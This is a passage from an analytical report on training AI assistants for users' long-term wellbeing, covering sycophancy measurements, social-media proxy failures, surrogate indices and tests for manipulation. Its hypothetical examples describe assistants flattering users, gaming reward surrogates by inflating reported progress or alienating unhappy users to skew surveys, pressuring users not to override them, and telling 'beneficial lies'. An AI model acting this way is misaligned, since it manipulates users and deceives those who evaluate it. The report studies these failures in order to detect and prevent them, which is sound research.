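Companies' statements about wellbeing have become more ambitious since the April 2025 update. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it wants ChatGPT to help people thrive and then get back to their lives. It said in the same statement that it checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a doubtful sign of usefulness, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependence in users of any age.

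Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025. This category concerns models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework commits Google to watching for a serious harm, which is a much narrower aim than improving users' lives.

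OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most detailed measurements so far. More than 170 clinicians helped the company define good and bad replies to people in distress, and the company used those definitions to retrain GPT-5.

| Subject | Weekly users with possible signs | Acceptable replies on hard test prompts, before and after | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
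|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | −39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | −42% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people. The third column comes from an automatic grader and compares two versions of GPT-5. The last column compares the new version with an older model, so the two columns can't be compared directly. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

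Both columns show ratings of replies. In OpenAI's tests, a good score for emotional reliance means that the model avoided content the company's rules forbid. On a similar test, the company's voice models improved from 0.72 to 0.91. A model could score perfectly while its users grew more attached to it, because kind and sensible replies can also give them a reason to return. The tests are still useful for catching plainly harmful replies, which the April 2025 review missed.

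Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use. An automatic system searched a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these overall, but 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't.

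Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations about relationships. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude judged which better followed Anthropic's constitution. To test the new models, the researchers gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, and the rate also fell on other subjects. Much else had changed between the models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the whole improvement to the new training data. It also notes that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

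*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave to the newspaper. It says that about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other personal conflicts, and that the company's researchers warn that ChatGPT's advice can inflame emotions. OpenAI hasn't released these findings.

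Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users with their use of AI. Wellbeing was generally more closely associated with people's attitudes to AI than with how much they used it. Deliberate use, for example, was associated with wellbeing. Using AI deliberately may improve wellbeing, or people whose lives are going well may find it easier to use any technology deliberately. Still, the result is a reason to doubt measures based only on time spent. Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders study its records, in a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

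### What social media companies learned about proxies

Social media companies have spent more than a decade looking for something better than engagement to optimise. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks, which had rewarded misleading titles, and began to favour watch time. It later began surveying viewers, who rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Few viewers answer, so YouTube trains a model on their answers to predict everyone else's, much as Meta predicted hearts.

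An experiment on Twitter supports asking people what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues had users rate posts from their normal feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and from a chronological feed. The normal feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer its political posts. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, anger and hostility fell. But this ranking also tended to remove posts from the other political side, so it may have strengthened echo chambers.

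Facebook's best-known attempt to improve users' wellbeing went wrong. In January 2018, it changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", after research suggested that contact with friends was better for people than passive scrolling. The company accepted that people would spend less time on the site. According to internal documents *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, the new formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. A holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100 points, while a post with 10 likes and an argument of 5 substantial comments would score 160.

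The formula did not distinguish warm exchanges from furious ones. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party told the company that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent. People on Facebook had to discover what the formula rewarded and change what they wrote, whereas training adjusts a chatbot automatically. Meta's training runs with the heart reward took only one to two days.

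Facebook had also given each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. It gradually reduced the weight of the angry face and set it to zero in September 2020. *The Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site didn't fall.

It is much harder to show that a better proxy improves people's lives. Tom Cunningham and colleagues brought together researchers and people who had worked on these systems for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). The paper reports that adding survey answers and quality measures to predicted engagement can increase retention, so a platform doesn't necessarily lose users by ranking on more than engagement. Changes in ranking could also alter how often people reported bad experiences such as harassment. But the effects on satisfaction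 and wellbeing were seldom large enough to detect in a typical experiment, even on platforms with millions of users.

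## Measuring delayed outcomes and using them in training

A developer who wants to reward lasting benefit first has to choose what to measure and when. For example, a nurse might spend six weeks asking an AI assistant whether to leave a hospital job, and receive 300 replies. Six months later, the nurse may be happier, be lonelier, make such decisions better or regret this one. Each of these changes has to be measured differently, and the developer then has to turn the result into a reward for the 300 replies.

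### Questionnaires, tests and estimates from text

Mitchell and colleagues review scales from psychology and related fields that developers could use to track chatbot users over months. Developers could also give users tests and ask them follow-up questions about a particular decision.

| Instrument | What it captures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction scale | A person's judgement of life as a whole | Many things besides the assistant affect it |
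| Flourishing scale | Meaning, relationships and growth as well as pleasure | Its parts can move in opposite directions |
| Loneliness scale | How connected a person feels to others | Nightly chats may ease the feeling while friendships fade |
| Dependence scale | Compulsive use of a chatbot, or attachment to it | People misjudge their own dependence |
| Delayed unaided test | What a person can still do alone | It covers a small part of a skill |
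| Regret or progress follow-up | Whether a decision or plan worked out | Luck matters, and people's standards change |
| Estimate from text | Signs of mood or belief in a user's messages | People don't write down everything they feel |

The best-known life-satisfaction scale has five statements, such as "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 5 to 35. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, the scale doesn't specify a period, so one person may think of the past month and another of the past ten years. If totals have a standard deviation of 6 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.6 points, which is the average change if six in ten people raise one answer by one point.

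Flourishing scales measure more than satisfaction. The PERMA Profiler, which Anderson and colleagues suggest using in studies of AI assistants, covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. If the nurse moves to intensive care, their positive emotion may fall while their sense of meaning rises. A developer who wants to combine these answers into one reward has to decide how much weight to give each part.

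Researchers have also written scales specifically for chatbots that measure compulsive use, emotional attachment and behavioural dependency. These scales rely on users' self-knowledge, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people can overestimate how useful a model is to them while misjudging how much they depend on it. Usage records can help, but they don't distinguish someone who can't stop from someone who has a lot of work to do.

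A delayed test taken without AI can measure what a person learned without relying on self-report. It suits a student better than the nurse, whose decision has no correct answer to check against. A developer could instead ask the nurse, "Would you make the same choice again?" or "How close are you to the goal you set in March?" The answers measure something close to what the nurse wanted from the assistant. But a good decision can turn out badly if the new employer goes bankrupt, and people tend to justify choices they can't undo. An assistant can also reduce regret by lowering the nurse's ambitions, which is easier to detect if the nurse's goal was written down before the first conversation.

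A model can estimate something such as loneliness from a person's messages, without a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues consider such scores weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts, and warn that a person who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. Ten remarks about depression in one evening may reflect curiosity, while ten spread over ten weeks may be a sign of illness, and a model given only the text may not be able to tell the difference. These estimates are especially risky as rewards because an assistant influences what people write. It could lower the measured sadness by changing the subject whenever a user sounded sad.

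### One outcome and 300 replies

Suppose the nurse leaves the hospital and reports strong regret six months later. The cause may be one careless reply in week two, the general tone of the advice, a new manager or a parent's illness. The credit-assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which actions contributed to a later result. Anderson and colleagues point out that as the time horizon grows, training drifts towards whatever signal is frequent and easy to get.

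The simplest solution is to give all 300 replies the same reward. Over enough users, helpful replies will come before good outcomes more often than harmful replies do, so the errors average out. But this takes many users. By the sample-size formula for trials, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two assistants takes about 1,570 people per group. If 40 percent drop out, each group has to start with about 2,620 people (1,570/0.6).

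One person's outcome therefore contains very little information about the assistant's effect. With half the people in each group, the two group averages lie 0.05 SD on either side of the overall average. The choice of assistant then explains 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of the variation in outcomes, and the rest comes from measurement error and everything else in people's lives.

That calculation compares whole assistants. If the 0.1 SD came in equal parts from 300 replies, detecting the effect of a single reply would take 300² = 90,000 times as many people, or about 141 million per group. Developers can avoid this by pooling replies of the same kind, such as answers to questions about savings, across all users, but then someone has to decide which replies count as the same kind. Testing 20 kinds at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce one false discovery on average if none of them had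 an effect.

A model can change while researchers wait for delayed outcomes. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that the results of a six-month follow-up would have applied to a model that users no longer had. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from companies and universities, reports the same difficulty at online platforms. Their long experiments often test a product that keeps changing, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the individual changes.

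### Three signals, from cheap to costly

Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals for long-term wellbeing. The easiest to measure are markers that a grader can score on a single reply: whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider someone else's point of view, and keeps comfort separate from agreement. A reply that includes "How does your partner feel about the night shifts?" would score well on the second marker. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers still have to check these markers against outcomes that matter.

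*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which an automatic score can be valid. The score may agree with human judgements of single replies, or it may predict which users do well. Neither shows that a change to the assistant that raises the score will also improve outcomes. The paper proves that a score can fully account for a change's effect on the outcome within every experiment and still provide no information, across experiments, about which changes help. A developer therefore needs a collection of past changes, each with its measured effect on both the score and the outcome.

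Schultzberg tried this with 183 changes to headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The resulting differences in rating explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how the changes affected clicks, so under Schultzberg's decision rule, every headline went to a live test. The example is somewhat artificial because clear headlines don't necessarily attract clicks, but the procedure would work the same way for markers of good advice.

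A grader's mistakes can also differ between versions of an assistant. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, a new version truly produces 2 percentage points more good replies than the old one. If the grader is 3 points less likely to recognise a good reply from the new version, the measured change is −0.25 points. Grading more replies makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

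The second signal comes from a value model, which reads part of a conversation and predicts its eventual outcome. The developer collects follow-ups from some users, trains the model on them, and uses its predictions for everyone. After 40 messages, for example, it might predict a 55 percent chance that the nurse will be satisfied with the decision. Value models provide a reward at every turn, but they can learn to detect signs of a good outcome instead of its causes. If people who write calmly tend to have fewer regrets, the assistant can earn reward by getting users to write calmly.

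The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by their later outcomes. The developer waits, finds one user who is glad about a decision and another who wishes they had seen the problem sooner, and trains the assistant to prefer the first conversation. Nobody has to identify which reply made the difference, but the labels are very noisy. If one version of an assistant produces outcomes that are on average 0.1 SD better than another's, a randomly chosen user of the better version will be better off than a randomly chosen user of the other only about 53 percent of the time.

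Anderson and colleagues would use these signals alongside separate targets for truthfulness, support and the user's agency, and set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

### Potential-based shaping

A developer with a value model can use it to spread a late reward over earlier replies. One way to do this is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It adds an extra reward after each step:

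extra reward = γ × (potential after the step) − (potential before the step)

The potential here is the value model's prediction, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. For simplicity, γ is 1 in this example. The potential is zero once the real outcome is known, and the final reward is 1 if the nurse is satisfied and 0 if not.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Extra reward |
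|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks about savings | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| It promises that everything will work out | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| The real outcome arrives | 0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |

The extra rewards add up to −0.50, the negative of the starting prediction, whatever happens during the conversation. If the assistant inflated the value model's prediction to 0.95, it would gain 0.45 during the conversation and lose 0.95 at the end. Shaping therefore leaves the ranking of possible behaviours unchanged.

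As Anderson and colleagues note, shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specifying the goal. If the developer has chosen a poor outcome, shaping helps the assistant pursue it sooner. Shaping also doesn't remove the noise from later events. The total reward from the first reply onwards is the real outcome minus 0.50, so a change of manager in month four still affects it. A developer can reduce this noise by crediting each reply only with the change in prediction that follows it, but then any error in the value model affects training directly.

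The guarantee also depends on the last row of the table. Many users will never answer a follow-up. If the developer keeps the extra rewards for these users but leaves out the final step, the assistant earns 0.45 for raising the prediction from 0.50 to 0.95, whether or not the nurse is better off.

### Surrogate indices

Economists often want to know about effects that take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received a treatment and some early results, called surrogates. The second records the same surrogates and the long-term outcome for other people, without any information about treatment. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome in the second set among people with given surrogates and background:

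index(s, x) = average outcome of people with surrogates s and background x

estimated long-term effect = average index of the treated group − average index of the control group

(The second line assumes that the researchers assigned the treatment at random.)

For an AI assistant, the outcome might be life satisfaction after a year, and the surrogates might be progress towards a goal and evenings spent with other people, both reported after a month. Suppose that, among past users, each extra point of progress goes with 0.5 more points of satisfaction, and each extra evening a week with 0.8 more. In a new trial, the assistant raises progress by 0.6 points and reduces evenings with other people by 0.25 a week. The estimated effect on satisfaction is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.25 = +0.10 points. The developer can use the data from past users to weigh the gain against the loss instead of guessing.

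Besides random assignment or something close to it, the method needs two assumptions:

- Surrogacy: among people with the same surrogates and background, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help to predict the outcome. The surrogates must carry the whole effect.
- Comparability: the surrogates predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data.

If the assistant also disrupts people's sleep and neither surrogate reflects this, the first assumption fails. Athey and colleagues show that researchers can't test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because the datasets don't include both the treatment and the long-term outcome for any one person.

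A test of the surrogate index used a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Using only the first 18 months of results, together with records from three other places, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The average effect over those 18 months was 11.7 points, higher than the nine-year figure because the effect later faded. With only three months of results, the index gave 1.1 points, so a good estimate still took more than a year of results.

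Technology companies have tested simpler versions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of data at Netflix agreed with those from 63 days about 95 percent of the time. But the 14-day data identified only 65 to 79 percent of the changes that were clear successes after 63 days. Experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe also thought effects rarely change direction over time.

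The exceptions they listed include changes to the quality of content, which is worrying for anyone studying flattery. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell 0.5 percent in three weeks but was above the comparison group's after three months. The long-term outcome in both examples is product use, so they don't show whether early measures can predict wellbeing.

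### When training targets the surrogate

Economists calculated the surrogate index for Riverside later, so the job trainers there weren't trying to raise it. A model trained on an index, however, will learn to do whatever raises it. Suppose the assistant ends every chat by listing the nurse's achievements, and her reported progress rises by 2 points but her real progress by only 0.2. The index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 points of satisfaction. If only real progress improves people's lives, the true gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points.

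Surrogacy has now failed because of the training. If two people both report progress of 7 out of 10, the one who used the trained assistant has probably achieved less, so knowing which assistant they used helps to predict how satisfied they will be, even when their reported progress is the same. Comparability has failed too, because a 7 no longer means what it meant among past users. Evidence that the index worked for last year's assistant therefore doesn't show that it works for this one.

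Sigerson and colleagues report a similar example, which a workshop participant called "metric gaming". A platform finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks on an advertisement without making anyone want the product. They recommend adding more surrogates, such as time spent on the seller's website, just as they recommend using several tests when schools might teach to one. Adding surrogates makes an index harder to game, though a model that trains on it for long enough may still learn to game it.

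Optimising a surrogate index can work when there are few options. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company's rule for choosing which customers to target did about as well when researchers based it on the index as when they based it on actual revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power. But *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) gives an example in which the rule that is best for the surrogate does worse than assigning the treatment at random. A language model can write almost anything, so it has far more options than either rule.

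### Training on some outcomes and holding back others

A developer can still train on early signals if it keeps other outcomes out of training and uses them only to check the result. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. But a follow-up that becomes a reward stops being an independent check, so the developer needs to have another one in reserve. One possible division is:

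| Aim | Used in training | Held back for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A short quiz without AI on the same day | New problems without AI a month later |
| Decisions | Reported progress after two weeks | Regret after six months, with goals recorded at the start |
| Wellbeing | Markers scored on each reply | Life satisfaction, loneliness and time with other people after six months |

The outcomes in the last column should come from real people whose conversations the developer doesn't use for training. This matters even for tutors, because simulated learning gains barely distinguished the competent ones. These outcomes should also be measured differently from the training signals. If the assistant has learned to make people report progress they haven't made, a second questionnaire will probably repeat the error, but a test or a signed job contract might reveal it.

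The checks also have to continue after release. Schultzberg points out that a company that approves changes on an automatic score alone stops measuring outcomes for those changes. If higher scores later stop leading to better outcomes, the company's remaining experiments may not reveal it. The company can address this by testing a random sample of the approved changes on users.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply a similar check to each new version of a model. They adjust a cheap grader's scores to match a small sample of expensive judgements, then collect a few more of those judgements for each version to see whether the adjustment still holds. In a test with 4,961 prompts, it held for three versions, but the adjusted scores were too high for a fourth that the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful. The expensive judge was GPT-5, so the test shows that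 the method can detect when a cheap grader's scores diverge from a better grader's, but not that either grader predicts what happens to people.

Held-back outcomes lose some of their value if a developer uses them to choose among many versions. With 1,570 people per group, chance alone makes a group's average vary by about 0.025 SD. If 16 versions are equally good, the luckiest will look about 0.045 SD better than average, which is nearly half the effect the trial is designed to detect. Repeated selection can also bring back an incentive to influence users, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training. Testing the winner again on new people corrects the inflated estimate but doesn't remove this incentive.

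Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are very useful for checking a surrogate. Two groups of 2,620 would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The harder part for a company with that many users is keeping two versions fixed for six months and persuading people to answer.

### Selective response and privacy

People who answer a follow-up can differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied with a decision and 40 percent regret it. If 30 percent of the satisfied users and 10 percent of the others reply, the satisfied respondents make up 18 percent of all users and the others 4 percent, so 82 percent of the replies are positive. Because the remaining 78 percent of users didn't reply, an evaluator with only these replies could conclude only that between 18 and 96 percent of all users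 are satisfied.

This error is worse when the survey is used as a reward, because the assistant can affect who replies. If it alienates the users with regrets so that only 5 percent of them answer, the positive share of replies rises to 90 percent without anyone being better off. A developer can compare response rates between versions of the assistant. It can also choose a random sample of the users who didn't reply and try hard to reach them, for example by paying them to answer. Sigerson and colleagues note a related bias in short experiments, which include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit while the experiment is running.

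Follow-ups also require a company to link private conversations to later facts about a person's health, work or relationships. Critics of outcome-based training object that it could encourage surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on engagement, which can shape people's lives without anyone checking how. They propose that users opt in and that companies collect as little data as possible. This is a reasonable answer to the privacy objection, but opting in makes the sample more selective.

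Mitchell and colleagues recommend technical protections such as local differential privacy, in which a person's device adds random noise to an answer before sending it. In a simple version, the device sends the true answer to a yes-or-no question half the time and a random answer the other half. The company can't be sure what any one person said, but it can still estimate what share said yes. The noise halves the measured difference between two groups, so if about half of people would say yes, the trial needs roughly four times as many participants, or about 6,300 per group instead of 1,570.

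Consent is harder to manage over a long period. The nurse may agree in March to share conversations about work, then start writing about a divorce in May. Mitchell and colleagues therefore favour dynamic consent, which lets people change their permissions during a study. People who withdraw may be those whose lives have changed most, so researchers should report how many left each group and when.

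## Who decides what counts as a benefit

Suppose the owner of a small café that loses 900 dollars a month asks an AI assistant every evening for ideas to bring in customers. Tonight the owner wants encouragement, but on a calmer day they said they would rather know early if the café can't survive. A financial adviser might tell them to close it, while a friend who remembers how much they hated working for other people might tell them to keep going for another year. Even with perfect follow-up data six months later, a developer wouldn't know which of these views the assistant should serve.

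### A mode that users switch on

Anderson and colleagues would let users partly decide what counts as a benefit. They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode aimed at long-term wellbeing. Ordinary preference training would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising. Users would also choose the assistant's role.

| Role | What the assistant does | With the café owner |
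|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Carries out the request | Lists ten promotions |
| Collaborator | Thinks the problem through with the user | Works out how many extra customers a promotion would have to bring in |
| Coach | Challenges the user when it matters | Asks whether any promotion could cover the loss, and what the owner will do if none can |

When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, using the user's stated goals or the evidence. For example, it might remind the owner that they had planned to stop before borrowing money and will have to borrow by March. The owner can reject the advice, change the goal or switch roles. The assistant would also look for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It would first slow down, name the pattern and offer a different role. It would suggest outside help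 only if that wasn't enough. Providers would disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat the tests after every major update.

Training could easily weaken the right to override the coach. Suppose a developer rewards the coach for users' outcomes after six months, and users who override it tend to do worse. The coach can then earn more reward by making people reluctant to override it, for example by sounding disappointed, even though they still have the option. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation in general, and a developer would need to check for this case.

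### Four objections to the proposal

Some people think preference training should remain the standard because it produces assistants that are easy to use and don't preach. Anderson and colleagues reply that they would leave the default alone and make the wellbeing mode optional. This keeps a useful product intact but limits how many people the mode can help, and those who choose to be challenged may be the ones who need it least. Allan Brooks, for example, had no reason to ask for a coach while he still believed ChatGPT's praise of his discoveries.

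Anderson and colleagues only partly answer the objection that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive. Making follow-ups opt-in and collecting minimal data addresses much of the privacy problem, but it doesn't make the measurements reliable enough to train on. In the earlier calculation, the choice between two assistants explained only 0.25 percent of the variation in people's outcomes. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for using follow-ups to evaluate assistants than for using them as rewards.

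Critics also call the aim paternalistic because it puts someone else's judgement of what is good for a person above the person's own. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should have choice, transparency and the right to override, but they concede that defaults, labels and the framing of the interface can still steer people, and they want these audited too. I would add that, even with audits, someone who switches on "coach" agrees to being challenged but may not know whether the developer trained the coach to raise life satisfaction, income or time spent with family. The reply succeeds only if users can see that target and choose a different one.

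The right to override can also conflict with what the user asked for earlier. On Sunday the owner may tell the assistant to hold them to a closing date in March, then in March tell it to forget the date. If the later instruction always takes priority, the mode can't provide the commitment the owner wanted. If it doesn't, the assistant enforces the owner's earlier wishes over their current ones. Anderson and colleagues favor the later instruction, which is the safer choice for software that may have misunderstood the person. As a compromise, a developer could let the owner choose in advance to have any change of role take effect the next day.

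Anderson and colleagues respond least convincingly to the objection that good product design is enough. They argue that a model trained for approval will keep undermining the instructions and buttons around it. This is plausible, and OpenAI did have to withdraw its April 2025 update after first trying to contain it with a new system prompt. But prompting alone has worked well in some cases, such as the Turkish school trial, where it removed the harm to exam results. Anderson and colleagues cite no experiment that compares a coach made by prompting with one made by training, so the case for changing the training objective still rests mostly on theory.

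### Present wishes, later approval and the good life

An assistant could aim for what the café owner wants now, what the owner will approve of on reflection or in hindsight, or what the developer or society considers a good life.

| Standard | What the assistant would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present wishes | Encourage the owner tonight | The owner may want something else by morning |
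| Reflective or later approval | Say what the owner will be glad to have heard | The assistant can influence what the owner is glad of |
| An account of a good life | Protect the owner's savings or their independence, depending on the account | The owner may not share it |

Philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as a benefit. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) sort theories of wellbeing into four families. Hedonic theories equate wellbeing with happiness, and conative theories equate it with the satisfaction of desires, including the desires people wish they had. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionist theories emphasise virtue and the exercise of human capacities. Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among the four, but a developer who trains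 a system on a single reward has to weigh them against each other.

They argue that users and communities should set the goals. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a person authorises a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. In their view, any central definition of the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism, and they contrast their approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values". They imagine a market in which, for example, a parent buys a homeschooling package for an AI model from an educational charity.

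This mostly shifts the problem to the buyer. A parent may buy the package for a child, who is the one learning from it. Adults who buy for themselves may choose whatever pleases them at the time, so a flattering package could sell best. Laukkonen and colleagues also want developers to favour values that leave room for liberty and pluralism. That is reasonable, but it is still a substantive view about how people should live together, and they accept that every alignment proposal has a cultural standpoint.

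*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues against training AI on aggregated preferences because many widespread preferences are harmful. It cites, for example, an estimate that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The paper proposes a fixed minimum standard under which an assistant should solve the user's problem as competently as it can while being factually accurate, honest and lawful. Once it meets that standard, the assistant can adapt to local values, such as how much weight a family gives to caring for older relatives.

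Critics object that this floor is a product of Western Enlightenment culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than popularity. For example, accuracy can be checked against reality, and competence against outcomes. The reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because someone has to decide whether a plan for the café succeeds by making money or by keeping the owner self-employed.

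Kazeev and Phan would base that decision on the user's goal. Their floor would forbid telling the owner that trade is recovering when it isn't, but it wouldn't determine whether the owner should close. So both papers leave much of the choice of goals to users, and they differ mainly on how much a developer should rule out beforehand.

### Approval that the assistant helped to produce

Letting users set the goal doesn't help much if the assistant has shaped how they judge the result. Kanwal and Tran propose a condition they call reflective endorsement, which requires that a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, measured from their state at the end, stay below some limit. A companion bot that talks a singer into preferring evenings at home could easily pass this test, so they combine it with separate limits on influence.

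People's later approval can be misleading even when no AI system is involved. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that after making a choice, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, which is often when people ask for advice. Past investment also makes people persist with failing plans. After another year, the café owner will have lost a further 10,800 dollars and may find it harder to say that staying open was a mistake.

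Users' later approval of an assistant's advice is weaker evidence that the advice helped if the assistant encouraged them to approve. To calculate how much weaker, we can assume that the advice helps half of all users and count everyone who doesn't later approve as regretting the advice.

| | Approve, if it helped | Approve, if it didn't | Chance it helped, given approval | Chance it helped, given regret |
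|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaves their judgement alone | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Assistant encourages approval | 98% | 80% | 55% | 9% |

In the bottom row, approval barely changes the starting estimate of 50 percent, while regret remains informative. A developer could therefore treat regret as a warning and give approval little weight. A randomised trial wouldn't remove the problem, because it would show overall approval rising from 60 to 89 percent even though the advice had helped no more people than before.

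Goals that users recorded before the first conversation are free of this influence, but earlier standards aren't always better. If the owner learns to read a balance sheet, they will judge the café differently, and with good reason. A tester therefore needs to know how the assistant changed the person's mind.

### Telling teaching from manipulation

Teaching gives people knowledge and skills they can use to judge for themselves. Persuasion by reasons aims at a particular conclusion, but the listener can examine the reasons and reject them. Manipulation works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or otherwise bypassing their judgement.

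Kazeev and Phan warn that a system trained purely on outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. For example, it might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients stick to it, or leave out facts so that someone abandons a doomed business plan. They call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because sycophancy deceives people to win their approval, while paternalism deceives them to improve their outcomes. They therefore make honesty a requirement that no benefit can outweigh.

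Checking the truth of each statement isn't enough either, because a tester also has to look at how the words affect people. Kazeev and Phan allow an assistant the same freedom as an honest doctor to choose framing, emphasis and timing. But Kanwal and Tran note that in classic experiments, people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. The following tests are one way to measure such effects.

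| Question | Test | Sign of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the advice follow the evidence? | Change the café's accounts from a loss to a profit and rerun the conversation | The assistant pushes the same conclusion |
| Is the user better informed? | Ask factual questions before and after, written by someone else and covering both sides | The user is more convinced but gets more facts wrong |
| Does the effect depend on framing? | Give the same facts in another order or form | The user's choice reverses |
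| Does the effect survive disclosure? | Tell the user what the assistant was aiming for and how it tried to get there | The user drops the new view |
| Does the assistant target weakness? | Vary only the user's loneliness, age or distress | Vulnerable users get more pressure |
| Does it accept a refusal? | Have the user say no | It adds guilt or keeps repeating the argument |

A tester can run the first test and the last two on simulated users, but the others require real people. No single test is sufficient. For example, an assistant could follow the evidence perfectly and still use guilt to get people to act on it. All text has some framing, so the third test needs a comparison with plainly written advice.

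Encouragement and guilt can both make a student practise more, so a reward for learning doesn't distinguish between them. The disclosure test helps because most students wouldn't mind finding out that a tutor had tried to encourage them, but many would resent finding out that it had tried to make them feel guilty. The test is better at detecting manipulation than at ruling it out, because false information can keep influencing people after someone corrects it. A view that someone still holds after disclosure may therefore have come from deception.

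### What people say they want

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Its British and American samples matched census figures. Participants were asked to imagine they were "instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to describe, in two to five sentences, the characteristics they wanted it to show consistently. They were also invited to add anything they didn't want to see. Answers averaged 40 words.

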